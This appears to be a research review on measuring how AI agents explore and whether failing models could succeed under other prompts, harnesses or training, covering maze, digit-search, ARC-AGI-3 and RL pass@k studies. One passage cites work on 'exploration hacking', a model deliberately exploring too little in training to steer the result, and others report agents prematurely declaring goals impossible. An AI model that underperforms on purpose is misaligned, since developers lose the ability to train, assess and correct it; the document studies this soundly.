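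With medium reasoning, GPT-5 revealed all of the first two mazes and 89% of the third. After seeing five example moves, it revealed all of the third. Random moves revealed 54%, 46% and 36% of the three mazes, respectively. Several models did worse than random moves, including Llama 3.3 70B, which revealed 16% of the second maze. These models tended to keep going up and right, and often got stuck in a corner for dozens of moves.

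GPT-5 had more reasoning here than in *Failing to Explore*, but it also had a map with the gaps marked and an explicit instruction to fill them, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. Still, the result rules out the conclusion that GPT-5 was unable to explore systematically.

A model that explored well could still fail to reach a particular place. GPT-5-mini revealed 99% of the second maze when asked to explore it, but never reached the goal when asked to navigate the same maze.

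### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well models explore when they have no other goal. They told models to look around and gather as much useful information as possible within 100 steps. For each environment, they listed checkpoints, such as places, important objects and things one can do with them, and calculated the share that a model found. The environments were ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, a setting for simple science experiments; and TextCraft, where an agent makes objects from hidden recipes.

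Averaged over the three, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. Newer models have since superseded both. The small open models found far fewer. Qwen3-4B found 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. The table gives the average number of steps each model took and the share of checkpoints it found.

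| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 steps, 19.3% | 63.4 steps, 32.1% | 50.8 steps, 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.8 steps, 11.2% | 7.4 steps, 15.4% | 8.7 steps, 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 steps, 35.5% | 87.8 steps, 29.3% | 21.9 steps, 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 35.5 steps, 32.8% | 43.4 steps, 12.9% | 14.5 steps, 10.8% |

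Task training may have damaged the models' ability to explore, or it may have taught them to finish quickly even when told to keep exploring. The step counts for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it learned to finish quickly. After training, it stopped after an average of about nine steps of a possible 100. It also found more checkpoints per step than before, but this is weak evidence for this explanation because the first few steps in a new place usually reveal the most.

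Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld does not fit this explanation. After training, it took nearly twice as many steps but found slightly fewer checkpoints than before. It may have been repeating actions. In the failed task attempts that Ye and colleagues examined, the task-trained model repeated 63% of its actions and never recovered from an error. A model also trained on exploration repeated 25% of its actions and recovered from about a fifth of its errors.

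An evaluator could better separate the two explanations by making the task-trained model use all 100 steps and comparing its coverage with the original model's after equal numbers of steps. If its coverage caught up, it had mainly learned to stop. If it kept repeating itself, a little training on exploration might show how hard the problem is to fix. Ye and colleagues trained other copies of both models on a mixture of tasks and exploration, with one exploration run for every five task runs. These copies completed more tasks than copies trained on tasks alone. This shows that such models can learn both, but not how easily a model trained only on tasks would recover its ability to explore.

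### Newer models and the format of memory

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Gemini 3.7. A grey mask hid one or two handwritten digits, and the model saw the image through a small window that it could move up, down, left or right. It could name the digits at any time and had up to 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two, enough to sweep the whole image. With no mask, the models identified single digits 83% to 99% of the time.

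The researchers varied what the model could remember. In one version it kept all its past glimpses. In another it kept only its own written notes, and in a third it also had to write down coordinates. They then measured coverage, meaning the share of the digits' ink that had come into view, and the revisit rate, meaning the share of moves that returned the window to an earlier position. For two digits, the results of three models were:

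| Model | Memory | Moves | Revisit rate | Coverage | Both digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Past glimpses | 13.7 | 6.3% | 53.9% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Notes | 33.8 | 45.1% | 61.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Notes and coordinates | 19.4 | 13.6% | 61.7% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Past glimpses | 21.5 | 20.2% | 61.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Notes | 38.9 | 25.4% | 80.5% | 13% |
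| Claude Opus 5 | Notes and coordinates | 28.6 | 13.6% | 75.4% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Past glimpses | 38.7 | 49.3% | 41.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Notes | 68.7 | 71.6% | 44.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Notes and coordinates | 61.4 | 46.1% | 55.6% | 0% |

With coordinates, Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 14 fewer moves without covering less, because it returned to old positions much less often. So what looks like poor exploration may be partly due to a poor record of where the agent has been.

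Some models stopped far too soon. In 1,600 runs with two digits and written notes, 323 answers named only one digit, and in 238 of those the model had seen no part of the other. These runs used about 15 of the 78 steps. More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which could look back at its past glimpses. At the highest reasoning setting in the study, it made 34 moves instead of 16, saw 76% of the ink instead of 35%, and got both digits right 29% of the time instead of 1%.

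With written notes, Claude Opus 5, by contrast, saw 80.5% of the ink but was right only 13% of the time. When Toh and colleagues pasted together the glimpses it had already collected and showed it the combined picture, its accuracy rose to 67% with no further exploration. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to put together what it had seen. The same treatment raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 0% to 4%, partly because it had seen much less.

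A harness that let models write files and run code also had very different effects on different models. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote programs to join its glimpses without being told to. It took more steps than in an ordinary conversation (41 instead of 28 for two digits), and its accuracy rose from 47% to 63%. GPT-5.6 Terra worked out a similar procedure and saved it in memory that persisted between runs, but used it in only about 2% of runs. Its accuracy on single digits was 32%, no better than the 35% it achieved without the harness by looking back at its glimpses.

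### Judging why a run failed

Replaying a run with the glimpses pasted together changes one thing while keeping the exploration the same. When researchers can't do this, they often read failed runs and label the causes. In *ODYSSEYARENA*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which newer models have since superseded. They found limited exploration in 38 runs, memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in only two. A run could have more than one label.

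The agents in these runs had to discover hidden rules. In one environment, each light responds to its switch only if certain other lights are on or off, and the agent has 200 steps to turn them all on. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 44% of attempts and people in 82%. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the rules, it succeeded every time, so it could carry out a solution.

That still leaves open whether the agent explored too little or drew the wrong conclusions from what it found, and the labels depend on the analysts' judgement. In one of the researchers' examples, light 3 works only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent turns on light 2, finds that light 3 now works, and concludes that only light 2 matters. One analyst might call this limited exploration, because the agent never tried light 3 with light 1 on, while another might call it a mistake in reasoning. Finding 38 out of 47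 is a good reason to test exploration directly, but it does not measure how many runs would have succeeded with more exploration.

### When low coverage is efficient

Coverage, the best value found and the revisit rate can rank the same agents differently. The best value found is usually closest to what a user wants, but an agent can find a high value by luck, and a low score does not show where the agent failed to look. Coverage does, but it also counts states that don't matter. The 22-query search of the tree finds the maximum after visiting only 3% of the nodes. In MaxSatSearch, 48 queries cover less than 0.2% of the 32,768 possible settings, yet 48 random settings have a better than 95% chance of including one that meets the important condition.

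A low revisit rate can reflect good memory or giving up early. When Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for a single digit with its past glimpses available, it revisited a position on 3.7% of its moves, but it made only 3.5 moves on average and saw 58% of the ink. Revisiting is also sometimes necessary, since an agent that wants to see all of a maze has to return from its dead ends.

Stopping early can also be sensible for an agent that would learn little from continuing. In *ULTRAHORIZON*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared runs of a fixed length with runs in which the model chose when to stop, using five models since superseded by newer ones. The models had to work out hidden rules, such as how an imaginary organism inherits its traits. When allowed to choose, DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls in the genetics task instead of 71, and its score rose slightly. In a task about sequences of letters,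 Qwen3-235B cut its calls from 99 to 25, and its score fell by more than six points. An agent with a better method than DeepSeek-V3's might still have learned a lot from the steps it skipped.

High coverage may also be a sign of inefficiency. Toh and colleagues mention an earlier test, ScrambleToolBench, that disguised what each tool did and sometimes changed it partway through. Agents in that test often searched exhaustively when they could have deduced the change.

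Exploring before a task helps only if it produces useful information. Ye and colleagues had different models explore an environment and write a summary, then gave each summary to the same Qwen3-4B model before it attempted a task. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while its own summaries lowered it by 2.2 points. In ALFWorld, even a model trained on exploration wrote summaries that hurt performance when it had only ten steps to explore.

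In the unchanged household, a model could succeed with low coverage. Task training cut Qwen2.5-7B's coverage there from 19.3% to 11.2% but raised its success rate on household tasks from 54.4% to 94.4%. Opening every cupboard is of little use to a model that has already learned where things usually are. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what some actions required and added distracting items, models trained only on tasks performed substantially worse. The model that had also trained on exploration and looked around before starting had the smallest drop.

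## Tests of whether a failing model could have succeeded

A language model that does better with a summary of its own history, or with several short runs instead of one long one, could do more than its first score suggested. In a process called elicitation, evaluators look for such improvements by changing a failing model's prompt, tools, incentives or training and seeing whether it starts to succeed. This applies experimentally the idea that an agent can do whatever it would succeed at if it tried, but evaluators have to guess which change would make the model try, or try in the right way.

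### What a success or a series of failures proves

One success settles more than many failures. If a model solves a problem once, it has some chance of solving it under the conditions of that test. Failures never prove that the chance is zero, but they limit how high it can be. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest value of p that the failures leave reasonably open:

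p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per try. A success rate below that bound can still matter if users can try many times. If p is the chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, but a 74% chance of failing all 300 tries of the test.

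| Tries, all failures | Upper bound per try | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 0.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, an evaluator would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

The tries also have to be independent. If the harness cuts off every answer before the end, 300 failures are no more informative than one. Failing 300 problems once each is also weaker evidence about any one of them than failing that problem 300 times. It bounds the average chance of success at about 1%, but the chance on any single problem could still be as high as 95%.

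All these bounds apply only to the evaluator's set-up. However many times a model fails with one prompt or harness, it might succeed with another, so changing the set-up can be more informative than running thousands of extra tries.

### ARC-AGI-3 at its launch

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how well AI systems explore. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the aim (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

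ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The score for people means every game is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two finished every level.

To find out how often luck would be enough, the designers also built a graph for each level of the states a player can reach from the start, and estimated how often random moves would win. In the first level of one game the chance is exactly 1 in 355, so a random player would win at least once in 300 tries 57% of the time. The general limit was 1 in 10,000, at which a random player would win at least once in 300 tries only 3% of the time. A single win on such a level is therefore good evidence of more than luck.

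The scores need some care, because they measure efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person would get 1%. To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number, so it gets either at least 4% for a level or nothing. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that finished the first level of every game just within the limit, and no other level, would score 0.27%.

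The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. These models had no tools and received a short prompt telling them to win. The harness carried each reply forward to the next turn.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness for these games that let a model run code to look up and process its own history. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose effective actions, so its zero without the harness had another cause. The second result leaves open whether a different harness would have helped.

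The foundation kept such results off its official leaderboard because a harness may contain its designers' own solutions. That is a fair reason if the aim is to compare models. But some gains from a harness may not come from its designers, and ARC Prize (2026) later reported some evidence of this. In June the leading open-source entry was a small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a light harness for writing and running Python. Tufa Labs, which built the entry, found that hand-built tools made the model worse and that it did better when it improvised.

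### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

By September 2026, a new model had solved nearly all of the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

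| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, scores differed by 36 to 81 percentage points between the two harnesses. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly affected them with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to repeat much of it at every turn, and that more effort partly makes up for the loss. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, so its advantage did not come from a larger computing budget.

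An evaluator with only the Standard harness would have put Astra's best score at under two thirds, badly underestimating what Astra could do on these games. That score is still a useful measure of a narrower ability, which is playing well when the model has to decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage this, and values the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

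The Provider Adapter seems the closer match for a comparison with people, since a person also remembers what she was thinking a move ago. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people to solve such games.

In a third setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then added a program for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. The people in the study had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

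Better harnesses don't account for all the progress since March. The launch harness and the Standard harness both let a model pass its own text forward, and under these similar conditions the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7%. Even so, a score on this benchmark reflects both the model and the harness, so it doesn't establish the limit of the model alone.

### Goals that agents called impossible

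An agent may also fail because it stops early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro long security tasks with a budget of 2,000 turns. Normally a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, for example to say it can get no further. Such replies ended 97% of DeepSeek's runs and 93% of MiMo's, nearly always with most of the budget unused.

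When the harness prompted the models to continue after they first stopped, 53 of 116 DeepSeek runs and 22 of 41 MiMo runs made further progress. Gains became rarer as the runs went on. In many runs, the models kept replying that they had finished, which used up turns without progress.

The runs were long enough that the models sometimes had to replace their history with a summary. Some summaries stated that a goal was impossible. At least one did so in 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's. Yet DeepSeek went on to achieve a goal it had called impossible in 43 cases, and MiMo did so in 18. (A case is one goal in one run.)

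These 61 successes show that an agent can be wrong when it judges a task impossible. An evaluator who ended the run at that judgment and recorded it as a finding would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not succeed.

The models still achieved most of these goals less often than other goals. DeepSeek later reached 10.6% of the goals it had called impossible, but reached the same goals in 21.8% of the runs where it had made no such judgement. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. This correlation doesn't show that the judgements caused the failures. They may have discouraged further attempts, since the models tended to stop sooner after a summary that contained one. But a model may also call a goal impossible because that run is already going badly, in which case it would probably have failed anyway.

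The comparison also favours the runs in which the model never judged the goal impossible. Those runs count as successes if the model reached the goal at any time, even before it wrote its first summary. In the other runs, only successes after the judgement count, because a model does not call a goal impossible once it has achieved it. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the judgements had no effect.

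### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Training is a stronger way to change a model, but success after training doesn't by itself show whether the model could already have succeeded or gained a new ability from the training. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these happens when training reinforces a language model's correct attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.

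Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

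One reason to expect this is that a common training method has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. If they all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. When a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail 98.4% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

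The opposing case began with ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which argued that the training can expand what a model is able to solve if it lasts long enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that long training with periodic resets led models to strategies the base model lacked.

Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 varied tries at each, and it was right 23.5% of the time on a single varied try. In another experiment, much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

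Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder problems from the AIME, a competition for American school students, to compare the base model Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. They also built a hybrid in which the base model writes everything except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices for the next word, or piece of a word, differ. At those positions, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice.

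| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid shows that most of the gain on a first try depends on a few choices. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. But when a fixed rule made the base model copy another of the trained model's habits, writing "Wait" at certain points, its success rate fell to 4.5%.

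Still, the table doesn't prove that the training added nothing. With 256 tries, the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model, so some of the trained model's choices were useful in ways its own score doesn't reflect. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. As Zhang and colleagues say, no finite number of tries reveals every solution a model could produce.

With many tries, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the graders checked only the answer. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. Luck may help the base model more than the trained model, because the base model's answers vary more. It gave 9.4 different answers on average in 16 tries at a problem, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base model's catching up at high numbers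 of tries may therefore be guesswork, and checking the reasoning in its rare successes would show how much.

Evidence that training can extend what a model solves usually comes from models that were specially prepared. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a teacher guided a model through problems it had never solved, and the model's pass@k then rose for every number of tries up to 256. This shows that the model could learn to solve more problems, but some of the new knowledge may have come from the teacher. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that learning from a stronger teacher raises pass@k even where reinforcement learning alone does not.

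Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits far more often than others, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits narrowed the range of images the network could get right in several tries. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits widened this range at first, but eventually narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones. A network trained by reinforcement learning from scratch didn't lose range in this way.

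Their experiments with language models also suggest that training on hard problems extends a model's abilities the most, but that long practice on them can make the model worse at easy ones. If a model learns to solve ten problems and loses the ability to solve ten others, its pass@k stays the same. An evaluator should therefore list which problems each model solves instead of comparing only the totals.

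Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing solution. Unless its settings exclude unlikely words, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. In that sense, training only makes existing solutions more likely. But a solution that goes from one chance in a trillion to one in ten is new for practical purposes. Whether a model could already produce a solution therefore has a definite answer only for a fixed number of tries. For a failing model, the useful question is whether it would have succeeded within the number of tries its users can run.

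Continued failure after training is also inconclusive. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploration Hacking* that a model might deliberately explore too little during training in order to influence the result.

### Comparing the parts of a task with the whole

An evaluator can also look for unused ability without finding a set-up in which the model succeeds. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how well models performed each part of a task separately, used the results to predict how well they should perform the whole task, and treated any shortfall as unused ability.

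In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For a block of 10 cm, one measurement is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of nine is off by about a third of a centimetre. The prediction works as follows:

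1. In a separate test, the model's only job is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors.
2. They simulate the tower task by adding errors of this kind to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then look tallest.
3. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate test.

The score, which they call goal-directedness, is

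(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

Two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's results on a separate test predict an average of 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is 1/2, because it gained 1 cm over random choice and the predicted gain was 2 cm. A model that measures badly in the separate test can still score 1, since the prediction allows for its errors.

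Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, on this and three other tasks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times in the larger tasks than when measuring was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more. Evidently, it had identified a step that would help and was able to take it.

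Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But the encouraged model still did much worse than its separate tests predicted. An incentive can reveal unused ability, as it did with the rats that ran a maze well only once there was food in it. But a small response to an incentive does not show that no unused ability is left.

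The method assumes that a model with the skill for each part of a task also has the skill for the whole task. A model might be good at measuring and at building but poor at keeping track of both, and the score would then count a lack of skill as a lack of effort. There is some evidence against this explanation, since the logs show that the models nearly always had the right general plan, and Everitt and colleagues found that longer conversations did not explain the drop in measuring. Even so, GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only job, yet did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. We can't tell from the score alone whether it stopped trying or lost track of where it was in the task.

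A model may also fall short because it is pursuing a goal that the evaluator did not set. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring every block nine times. A model that skips measurements for this reason could have built a better tower.

### Reading a model's map and plans

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model to see why it fails. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B could move to a goal on a grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore. It made more wrong moves when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no measurable difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just following a habit such as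 always going right.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the numbers inside the model just before it began to reason. The result is a rough map of how the model seems to represent its own position, the goal and the walls. About 70% of the map's cells were correct. The probes located the model and the goal to within two cells on average, but were much less accurate about the walls.

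The researchers used this map to check whether wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been. These moves look like sensible steps by an agent that is mistaken about where things are. A clearer picture of the grid might help such an agent, but a stronger incentive would not.

The figure probably overstates how many errors came from a mistaken map. In an open area, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a careless move will often fit a slightly wrong map by chance. In mostly open grids, 88% of wrong moves fitted the map, compared with 37% in the most maze-like grids. The probes also make errors. Averaged over grid sizes, 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid but only 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the model must have had some information that the probes missed.

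Other probes were used to test whether the model planned ahead. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before it reasoned, a probe could predict all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore held some information about later moves, but the probes could not read a full route from it.

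Some of the model's errors had a different cause. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, and when it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The detours therefore did not happen because the model couldn't find the way. The researchers suspect it had learned from games in its training data that keys are worth collecting.

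A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes had used to reconstruct the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when activations in all layers were replaced at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. The reconstructed map may therefore match the model's mistakes without causing them.
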